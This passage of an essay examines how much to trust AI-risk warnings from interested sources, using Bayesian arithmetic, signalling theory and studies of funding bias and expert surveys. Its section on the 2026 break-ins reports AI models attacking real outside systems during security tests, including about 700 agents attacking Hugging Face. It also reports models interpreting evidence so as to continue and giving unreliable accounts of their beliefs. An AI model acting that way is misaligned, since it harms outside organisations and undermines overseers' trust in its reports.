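Andreessen, one of Leading the Future's largest donors, accepts a similar point about public alarm. In *Availability Cascades*, a post that doesn't mention AI, he uses Kuran and Sunstein's theory to explain why so many people suddenly worry about the same subject. He also calls startup founders availability entrepreneurs, since they need the public to notice their products. He writes that nobody can judge a topic's importance by "the presence, or size, or absence, of a cascade". By that rule, the reaction to Coxon's resignation isn't evidence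 that AI is safe.

The argument about China also has to be judged separately from Andreessen's investments, even though he would profit if it persuaded Congress to leave AI companies alone. Whether an American slowdown would give China the lead depends on how far behind Chinese companies are, how many advanced chips they can get, and whether the two governments could verify an agreement to slow down together.

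## How much a warning from an interested source is worth

When a campaign group warns of a catastrophe, skeptics often answer that the group would say so whether or not it was true. That may be a good reason to think the warning tells them little, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Concluding that it is false for this reason alone is the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a claim is true solely by its source.

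*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control because a study shows that her constituents won't elect her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If she had lost campaign money by taking it, people might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make the position right.

The source of a belief can still be good evidence of whether it is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *The Genetic Fallacy* that people who can't check the chess computer Deep Blue's search themselves trust its moves because they know how its program searches. Klement adds that reasoning from a belief's source supports beliefs more easily than it refutes them. A belief that comes from a reliable process, such as seeing a cat on a mat in daylight, is probably true, but an unreliable process doesn't make a belief probably false.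 For example, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is right about half the time. A claim's source is a reason to conclude that the claim is false only if the source is wrong more often than it is right, and Klement thinks such sources are rare.

Pointing out a motive can defeat an argument without refuting its conclusion. Suppose someone argues that AI is dangerous because its danger best explains why hundreds of experts fear it. A critic can fairly offer another explanation, for example that people who already feared AI chose to work on it. Klement regards this reply as legitimate, even though it resembles the fallacy. If it succeeds, the experts' fear no longer shows that AI is dangerous, but AI could still be dangerous.

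### The arithmetic of a warning

A formula from probability theory, Bayes' rule, gives the amount by which a warning should change someone's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe what the listener believed before the warning, and the posterior odds describe what she should believe after it. As with Jacob Coxon's resignation, the likelihood ratio compares the chance of a warning if the risk is serious with the chance of one if it isn't.

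If a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a risk is serious, her odds are 1 to 9. If a campaign group would warn 95% of the time when the risk is serious and 80% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio of its warning is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.19. The warning raises her odds to 1.19 to 9, a probability of about 12%. The table compares the group with a disinterested source, which gains nothing either way, and a reluctant one, which loses something by warning.

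| Source | Warns if the risk is serious | Warns if it isn't | Likelihood ratio of a warning | 10% becomes, after a warning | 10% becomes, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 12% | 3% |
| Disinterested source | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% | 5% |
| Reluctant source | 30% | 2% | 15 | 63% | 7% |

The reluctant source fails to warn about 70% of serious risks, so its silence means little. But its warning is the most convincing, because it almost never warns needlessly.

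The campaign group's silence is more informative than its warnings. It keeps quiet about only 5% of serious risks but 20% of the others, so its silence cuts the listener's estimate of the chance that a risk is serious by more than two-thirds. But with these figures the group warns about 82% of the time, so it is seldom silent.

The same calculation works for a company with an interest in reassurance. Suppose it calls its product safe 95% of the time when the product is safe and 80% of the time when the product is dangerous. Its reassurance lowers a 10% estimate of danger only to about 9%, while an admission of danger raises the estimate to about 31%.

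All these rates are invented, and the results depend heavily on some of them. If the reluctant source warns needlessly 5% of the time instead of 2%, its warning raises the estimate to 40%, not 63%. At 10%, it raises the estimate only to 25%. The result is less sensitive to the campaign group's rate of needless warnings. If that rate fell from 80% to 50%, the group's warning would raise the estimate to 17% instead of 12%. The reluctant source's warning looks like the strongest evidence, but its strength depends on a small rate that is very hard to measure, because a source that rarely warns leaves few past warnings to count.

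The listener's starting point also matters, as the next table shows for the original rates.

| Belief before the warning | After the campaign group warns | After the disinterested source warns | After the reluctant source warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 6% | 13% |
| 10% | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| 50% | 54% | 86% | 94% |

Two people who fully agree on how reliable a source is can still disagree about the risk after hearing its warning if one started with an estimate of 1% and the other with 50%. Much of the disagreement over AI risk could come from such different starting estimates, and arguing about the motives of the people who give warnings won't resolve that part.

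### Ten groups with one funder

Ten warnings are much stronger evidence than one if the groups decide separately whether to warn. Suppose ten groups each warn at the same rates as the campaign group. The chance that all ten warn is 60% if the risk is serious (0.95 to the tenth power) and 11% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 5.6, so the listener's probability that the risk is serious rises from 10% to 38%.

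Now suppose that one funder decides for all ten groups, with the same rates of 95% and 80%. Whenever one group warns, the other nine do too, so their warnings add no evidence and the listener's estimate should stop at 12%. If the groups are equally likely to be following the funder or deciding separately, her estimate should reach only 16%.

When the groups are separate, most of the information comes from the lack of dissent. If nine warn and the tenth doesn't, the listener's estimate returns to about 12%. A listener who counts ten warnings as separate evidence should therefore ask whether any of the groups could have stayed silent without losing its funding.

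Groups can make the same mistake even without a shared funder. People with different employers who rely on the same forecast will all be wrong if it is wrong, and an organization's members will tend to agree if they joined because of their views (the selection effect described earlier). Ten groups with one funder could still provide nearly independent evidence if each ran its own experiment and would publish any result.

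### Cheap talk

Economists call statements cheap talk when the speaker faces no penalty for lying and the listener can't check what is said. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a speaker who knows more than the listener and wants something different can use cheap talk to convey a rough range but not an exact figure.

An example based on the standard version of their model, which Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) explain in a survey of the experiments, shows why. Suppose that the size of a danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the public wants to match its effort to the danger. A campaign group knows the true figure and always wants the public's effort to be 10 points above it. If the public believed exact figures, the group would add 10 to each of them. Once the public learned to subtract 10, the group would add 20, and so on until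 the figures meant nothing.

The group can still usefully call the danger "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30). The public responds to each word with the middle of its range, 15 or 65. If the danger is really 20, the group wants an effort of 30. Calling the danger high would produce 65, far more than it wants, so it honestly says "low" and settles for 15. At a danger of exactly 30, the group wants 40 and is equally unhappy with either response, so the boundary falls there.

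If the group wanted only 1 point more than the public, it could distinguish as many as seven ranges. If it wanted at least 25 points more, it could convey nothing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) gives the extreme cases, in which a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything and one with directly opposed interests can reveal nothing.

Cheap talk therefore informs listeners only if the speaker would dislike an excessive response as well as an inadequate one. A group that wants as much alarm as possible, whatever the danger, has no reason to call the risk low, so its warning that the risk is high is uninformative. A group can say something useful if a panic would embarrass it or if it also cares about other problems that need money. So can a company that wants calm but would suffer if its customers were unprepared for a real danger.

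According to Blume and colleagues, a persistent theme of laboratory experiments is that people reveal more than the theory predicts. Some people evidently dislike lying even when lying would benefit them. But these experiments mostly involve individuals playing for small sums. An organization's press office can choose its words more carefully, and its staff can share the responsibility for a misleading statement.

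### When silence is bad news

Some statements are easier to check, such as a company's published test results. Economists use disclosure games to study speakers who can hide information but can't lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, treats these games and cheap talk as two ends of a range, because real speakers can usually lie, but at some cost.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that such speakers may end up revealing almost everything. Suppose every company has a safety score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest and all five scores are equally common. If nobody published a score, customers would assume an average of 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 would gain by publishing. Customers would then infer that the silent companies had scores of 1 to 3, averaging 2, so companies with a 3 would publish too. Companies with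 a 2 would then publish to avoid being grouped with the 1s. In the end, customers could correctly infer that any company still silent had a 1.

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this reasoning with 324 people. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. The receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

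Senders reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s, but only about 45% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. The theory predicts that they would report every 2, but they had good reason not to because receivers were too trusting. Without feedback, receivers guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average when the sender said nothing, which was above the true average. When the numbers ran from 1 to 10, receivers guessed 3.4 after silence, but the true average was 2.6. Receivers who learned the real number after every round became more skeptical, and their average guess fell to 1.9.

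Outsiders rarely get such feedback about AI companies, so they probably give silent companies too much benefit of the doubt. But they can read silence as bad news only if they know that the company has the information and could easily publish it in a form others could verify. A company may keep quiet because it never ran the test, or because the details would help criminals. Jin and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that sellers may choose not to investigate their products so that nobody can demand the results. If a company never tests whether its model can help build a weapon, outsiders can't tell its silence from that of a company with a frightening result. Silence would be easier to interpret if the law required companies to run certain tests.

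Even a genuine result can mislead if the speaker chose it from several. Suppose a test indicates danger 5% of the time when there is none. If a campaign group runs it ten times and publishes only the most alarming result, it has a 40% chance of publishing a false alarm. A company that publishes only its most reassuring result creates false reassurance in the same way.

Competition between interested parties can help, since each side can reveal what the other hides, but Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that it is neither always necessary nor always enough. A sophisticated listener who knows the speakers' interests may learn everything from a single speaker by treating silence as bad news. An unsophisticated listener may be misled even when several speakers compete, although competition helps more if their interests are sufficiently opposed.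 Ten AI companies that all want the public to stay calm therefore provide less protection than one company and one well-informed critic.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that adding speakers can leave a listener knowing less. When disclosure is burdensome, speakers may reveal less if they expect others to reveal information.

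### Costly signals

A speaker can make a claim more believable by making a sacrifice to support it. Economists call this a costly signal. It is informative only if the sacrifice is worthwhile for people whose claim is true and not for people whose claim is false. In the 1970s the economist Michael Spence explained how a degree could be evidence of a job applicant's ability even if the applicant learned nothing useful at university, as long as earning it was easier for able people than for others.

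Suppose pausing its work would cost a company $500 million and improve its reputation by an amount worth $200 million, for a net cost of $300 million. A company that thinks its work is dangerous, and would pay $400 million to reduce the danger, would pause. A company that sees no danger wouldn't. But if the gain in reputation were worth $600 million, both would pause, and outsiders would learn nothing about what either believed. By this reasoning, Anthropic's delay of its next model is informative only if the delay cost the company more than it gained in reputation.

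Making a sacrifice can show that a speaker believes a warning, but not that the warning is right. People have given up their savings to prepare for the end of the world, which did not come on the date they expected.

### Experiments on statements against interest

A statement against interest is one that harms its speaker in some way, and psychologists have tested whether such statements persuade people. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment that Wood ran with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, published the same year. Participants read about a town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its methods at once and risk financial trouble, or change them gradually and risk permanent damage to the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favor of the environment.

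Some participants learned that the speaker had previously worked with environmental or industrial interests. Others learned that his audience consisted of company workers, or of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism. He was more persuasive when his speech went against what participants expected from his past or his audience.

Participants discounted the two kinds of expected speech for different reasons. When the lawyer's past explained his views, they thought him sincere but doubted that he saw the facts accurately, which Eagly, Wood and Chaiken called a knowledge bias. When he told his audience what it wanted to hear, they thought him insincere, a reporting bias. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, also argue that people can see a source as biased without seeing it as untrustworthy.

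The difference between being sincere and being right matters when judging warnings from people who resign from AI companies. Jacob Coxon's loss of his Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said. It doesn't show that he judged the danger correctly, since he could have been sincerely mistaken however much he lost.

Speakers don't always gain trust by arguing against their interests. In Petty, Fleming and colleagues' *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (2001), 66 students read part of a letter about who should receive a university scholarship. The writer was a Black student whose parents hadn't attended the university. In some versions he argued for himself or for another finalist, and in others he argued that the scholarships should go to minority students or to the children of alumni. Readers trusted him more when he argued against his own interest, but not when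 he argued against his group's. Petty and colleagues had expected this, because someone who opposes his own group can look disloyal as well as unselfish.

Arguing against his group did surprise readers, and in a second experiment such surprise made people examine the arguments more closely. But earlier research by Joseph Priester and Richard Petty had found that listeners trusted a speaker who sacrificed his own interest and looked less carefully at his arguments, especially if they didn't enjoy thinking hard. A personal sacrifice can therefore make a weak argument more persuasive, which is a reason to read the arguments of someone who has resigned in protest as carefully as anyone else's.

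Statements against interest also persuade people in politics. In 2009 Republicans spread a false rumor that President Obama's health care plan would create "death panels" to decide who deserved treatment, and a poll the next year found that 33% of Americans believed it. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) tested several corrections and found that a Republican denying the rumor could lead both Republicans and Democrats to reject it. Berinsky links this to a model by the political scientist Randall Calvert, in which biased advisers are especially informative when they reject a policy that listeners expected them to support. The campaign group's silence in the first table is informative for the same reason. But Berinsky also found that repeating the rumor strengthened it, even with a correction, so an organization that denies an alarming claim may help to spread it.

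UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* describes a study by Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs. Participants read a Republican senator's denial of human-caused climate change, followed in some versions by a correction from a scientist, a Democrat or a Republican. The Republican's correction was the most persuasive, although all the corrections were worded much alike. Speaking out can hurt a Republican politically. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?*, note that Bob Inglis, a congressman from South Carolina, lost a primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

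But a politician usually knows less about the climate than a scientist does, so listeners who trust him more are responding to his sincerity, not his knowledge. These experiments show what persuades people, which isn't always what should persuade them. Wood also mentions earlier studies that did not find the effect.

### When nobody agrees what the interest is

Critics and defenders of AI companies disagree about whether a company gains or loses by warning about its own product. Suppose a listener thinks both equally likely. If the company gains, it behaves like the campaign group in the first table, and if it loses, it behaves like the reluctant source. She might expect its warning to move her estimate to about 37%, halfway between 12% and 63%.

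She should raise her estimate only to about 14%. A company that gains from warnings gives them far more often than one that loses by them, so a warning she hears probably came from the kind that gains. Averaged over both kinds, the company would warn 62.5% of the time if the risk is serious and 41% if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. A company's warning is strong evidence only if the listener is already fairly sure that warning hurts the company, and whether it hurts Anthropic is disputed.

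### Objections to discounting interested sources

Motives are easy to invent, so a critic who says that Anthropic warns about AI to advertise it could also have said, if Anthropic had called AI safe, that it was protecting its sales. Someone who would blame self-interest either way is claiming that the company's statements contain no information. If that is right, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a listener who started at 10% should stay there. The warning gives her no reason to go below 10%, although people who dismiss a warning as salesmanship often sound reassured by it. A motive deserves more weight if it implies that the company would make some statements and not others, and the company then makes only the ones it would gain from.

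Another objection is that everyone has some interest. University researchers want grants, newspapers want readers, and a professor who has written a skeptical book wants to be proved right. But interests differ in how much they change what a person says. Although dentists earn money from fillings, a recommendation from a dentist who advises them for 20% of patients is much more informative than one from a dentist who advises them for 90%. Treating both as equally biased because both are paid would mean ignoring useful advice. Even the disinterested source in the first table warns about 10% of the risks that aren't serious.

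People may also discount only the sources they disagree with. PsyPost's *Persuasive messages with ulterior motives are more effective* reports on research in Brazil after the 2018 presidential election, in which participants read an economist's praise for the new president's economic policy. Some learned that the economist wanted a government job. The research found that messages with ulterior motives work better on people who already agree with them, partly because people want to keep seeing themselves as consistent.

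The effect of such one-sided doubt can be large. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 10% hears five warnings and five reassurances, and that each warning independently doubles the odds of danger while each reassurance independently halves them. If she treats all ten alike, she stays at 10%. If she dismisses the reassurances as industry propaganda, she ends at 78%, and if she dismisses the warnings as fundraising, she ends below 1%. In both cases she can point to real interests behind the sources she dismissed, and she has made no error about any one of them, but she is wrong to apply the rule to only one side.

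The best reply to "they would say that" is often an argument that listeners can check for themselves. Klement observes that an argument's soundness depends on its premises and logic, not on who makes it. If a campaign group publishes its data and calculations, readers who can follow them need to trust the group much less. Similarly, engineers could check Drexler's claim that tiny factories don't need to copy themselves.

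Judging a warning by its argument still requires some trust. An interested group can publish ten sound arguments for its side and none of the good ones against it. Many readers can't judge a technical argument, so they have to decide whether they trust the people who can. Most readers also can't check some premises. Anyone can examine the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, but only a few people can see what happened in a company's private tests. When a warning combines the two, readers can judge the argument on its merits and use the likelihood ratio for the claims they can't check.

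## Checks an outsider can make

Someone outside a company or campaign group can still find out who paid for a claim and whether its source has been right before. Researchers have tested checks like these, mostly in medicine and forecasting, with mixed results.

### Following the money

Medicine has the best evidence on whether a sponsor's interest predicts what researchers find, because most trials declare their funding and there are thousands to compare. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers study industry money as if it were a drug, comparing studies that received it with studies that didn't. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 such comparisons, covering more than 8,000 trials, for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. They found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others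 to report favorable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions.

A ratio of 1.34 can mean a large drop in unfavorable conclusions. If 67% of independent studies favored a product, about 90% of sponsored ones would, so the unfavorable share would fall from 33% to about 10%.

Reading the methods would not have exposed the bias, because Lundh and colleagues found sponsored studies no worse than others on the usual tests of quality, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. A company can run its trials well and still bias the evidence by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, or by not publishing trials with unfavorable results. Comparing a paper's conclusions with its own results does help, since the two agreed less often in sponsored studies.

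Openness is a poor guide too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials that made their full protocol available favored the sponsor no less often than the rest (90% against 84%). Only five of the 409 trials shared their data.

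Sponsored research doesn't always exaggerate. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in studies that industry hadn't sponsored. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored papers drew favorable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs to know if its drug works, much as Exxon's managers needed a good climate forecast, so it has less reason to slant its measurements than its published conclusions.

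Knowing who sponsored the research helps a reader predict the average finding across many studies, but not whether a particular study is wrong. Nobody has compared thousands of AI risk studies by funder, so readers can still only guess how much to discount an AI company's reassurance or a campaign group's warning.

### When sources admit their interest

Disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and guessed its value, with advice from other students who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate and others when it was high. Only some of the guessers whose advisers earned more for high guesses were told about that incentive.

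| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Advisers exaggerated more once their interest was disclosed. The guessers discounted the advice, but by too little, so they guessed higher than people who did not know about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt entitled to exaggerate after giving fair warning. The advisers may also have been trying to offset the discount they expected, like the campaign group in the earlier example that adds 20 points because the public subtracts 10.

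Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. In 2013 Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported that people who are told of an adviser's conflict of interest trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing looks like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. A year later Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it.

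People who read about AI at home don't feel this pressure, and a newspaper that names a group's donors is disclosing someone else's conflict of interest. But readers may still not discount the group's claims enough.

### Scoring old forecasts

An outsider can compare a source's past predictions with what happened. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, according to VentureBeat. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven famous mathematical problems on that list.

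Anyone could pick that example to make the researchers look slow, so a fair score needs every question. They also gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could do several more practical tasks, such as building a website that processes payments, which AI can now do. Their longer-range forecasts have varied widely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a group of researchers who answered in 2016 and again in 2019. Their date for an even chance of AI matching people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076. The 2023 survey, presented in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), put the date at 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey did.

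An outsider can also score the AI Futures Project, because *AI 2027* put dates on its predictions. In December 2025 the group pushed its forecast for fully automated coding about three years later. It then graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In November 2026 it moved its forecasts earlier. All the forecasters in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029.

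A group that cared only about raising alarm would not have published the calmer forecast. But the group graded its own work, and its dates were never precise, since they moved by years in both directions within twelve months. The 2027 forecast will soon be easy to check. If it is right, the group will have shown that it can predict when AI becomes powerful, but it could still be wrong about what happens next.

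### Asking people with different stakes

AI researchers at universities have less to gain from alarm than campaigners do, and some of them would lose if the public turned against their field. This is why Alexander cited the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which over half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

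AI Impacts is a risk-focused organization, so its survey needs checking too. Katja Grace, who leads it, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the figures for 2023. The group wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues, paid those who took part, and got responses from about 15%. If half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from 7.5%, if no nonrespondents agreed, to 92.5%, if all of them did.

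Other evidence narrows that range. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, not risk, and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median answer of 5%, the same as respondents overall. Women were less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond but gave higher estimates of extinction. Grace argues that there was little incentive to please funders because money for the survey was easy to find. Readers can check her numbers but must take her word about the funding.

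The wording of the question is a bigger problem. The 2023 survey asked it in three ways, and the share of researchers who answered above 10% ranged from 41% to 51%. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the third, which asked about people's inability to control AI. A campaigner who quotes the share and an AI company that quotes the median are both reporting the survey correctly. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance to machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116, although occupations are made up of tasks.

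Grace also concedes that the question covers more than extinction, and that respondents may think literal extinction much less likely than the headline figure. In another study, Karger and colleagues showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The participants' estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of nearly a million. Grace replies that this effect has been found only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% would hardly write 5%.

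A survey's results depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a nearly identical question to the audience of an event at Harvard, and the median answer was in the 40–60% range. People who attend an event on AI and extinction represent only people who attend such events, so the comparison is a good measure of how strong a selection effect can be.

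But the researchers with no stake are often the ones who know the subject least. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, however skilled at machine learning, had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Critics can therefore dismiss the worried specialists as self-selected, while campaigners can dismiss the calm majority as uninformed. The survey doesn't show which is right, but it does refute the claim that only AI companies and campaigners are worried.

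Journalists are another group with different stakes, though they have their own reasons to prefer a dramatic story. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted the harms described in English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 into six categories. Existential risk ranked fifth in the coverage, ahead of only environmental damage, and the emphasis varied with the politics of the outlet. If campaigners were trying to make extinction the main story, they had not succeeded by then. The ranking measures what editors chose to print, so it can't show how dangerous each risk is.

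### Putting skeptics and the concerned together

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament to get 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to learn from each other. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but the gap hardly narrowed.

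The institute has since scored the tournament's early questions. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters by more. However, the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

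In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 participants who were concerned about AI, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, roughly one percentage point out of 20.

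Neither group moved much toward the other. Their views were closer on the very long term, with the skeptics giving a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years. Much of their dispute was about how soon and how suddenly things could go wrong, and neither group's incentives would explain that disagreement.

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly so that their short-term forecasts can be scored before their long-term ones come due. The institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant. After the mathematical results of 2026, the 28% looks too high. One critic has argued that the institute misreported the answers to this question, so even here it helps to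 read what the panelists were asked.

### The break-ins of 2026

Four leading AI companies admitted in 2026 that their models had entered real outside systems without permission. This claim is about events, so an outsider can check it against other people's reports.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed break-ins by its models at three organizations during security tests and encouraged other developers to search their own records. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A week later, Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar case, and Willison (2026) noted that Google had confirmed one too. OpenAI has had at least two cases, one at the AI company Hugging Face and another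 at an Australian government portal for Medicare data.

| Company and target | When it happened | When it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, a fourth case | January | September |
| Google, three companies | May | September |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | June | Government told in September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | July |
| Meta, one unnamed company | Not stated | August |

All these companies had reasons to say nothing, since an admission invites lawsuits and new rules. Anthropic also had a reason to speak, because its September report cites the incidents in support of the coordinated slowdown Amodei wants. The confirmations from Meta and Google are therefore especially useful. Fortune (2026) quotes Meta's spokesperson as saying that its model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances", and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during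 security testing sandbox error*, called the company's statement very brief and vague. A company trying to advertise its model's power would probably have given more detail.

However, the companies' accounts are not fully independent. According to Willison, the testing firm Irregular ran the Google test and was also involved in the incidents that the other three companies disclosed. Several similar failures may therefore share a cause, which would make them weaker evidence of how AI agents behave elsewhere, though the failures still happened. Outside the companies, the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by an Anthropic model in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given that model internet access.

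The companies' early accounts understated what had happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records but missed a set that included the January case. It found that set only while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and it regretted relying on what they had written about their own beliefs.

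OpenAI's case followed the same pattern. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported METR's finding that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack over six days, rather than the one or two that people had assumed.

An incomplete search can only miss incidents, so the counts could only rise or stay the same. Anthropic's explanation of the models' behavior could have become more or less worrying, and it became more worrying. A handful of corrections doesn't establish a pattern, but a reader should treat a company's first account as a minimum.

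Outside inspection helps most when the inspector can publish what it finds. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms vary:

- In May METR (2026) published its view that an Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.
- In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.
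- In November Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it listed what was missing.

Anthropic agreed to give METR at least eight weeks of wide access to investigate the break-ins, including access to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. Companies aren't always this open. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their reports on the Hugging Face attack on the same day, but Forlini (2026) also promised, in the headline of *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, to cover what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

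Outsiders are least able to check what an organization has not disclosed. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, but the government did not know about the breach for about three months. OpenAI was open about Hugging Face in July, but that was not all it had to report. In August, a letter to Meta from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards and a duty to disclose such incidents.

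### A 10% chance of extinction

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. An outsider can learn much less by applying the same checks to this estimate.

Nanda's interests could push his estimate of the risk up or down. Google sells AI and would probably prefer a calmer public, while safety researchers matter more if the danger is large. Even if one motive clearly dominated, knowing that would help explain why he spoke, but it wouldn't show whether the figure should be 10% or 1%.

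People with different stakes disagree widely about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton has put it between 10% and 50%, and Daniel Kokotajlo at about 80%, according to Alexander. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, once put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at 50%. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term", as reported by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration said 0.12%. The highest of these figures is more than 600 times the lowest, though they don't all describe the same outcome. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who were also divided over the risks and the timing.

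A track record can't settle it either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 1%. If people are still here in 2100, the first will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so even after more than seven decades, the evidence would only slightly favor the second forecaster.

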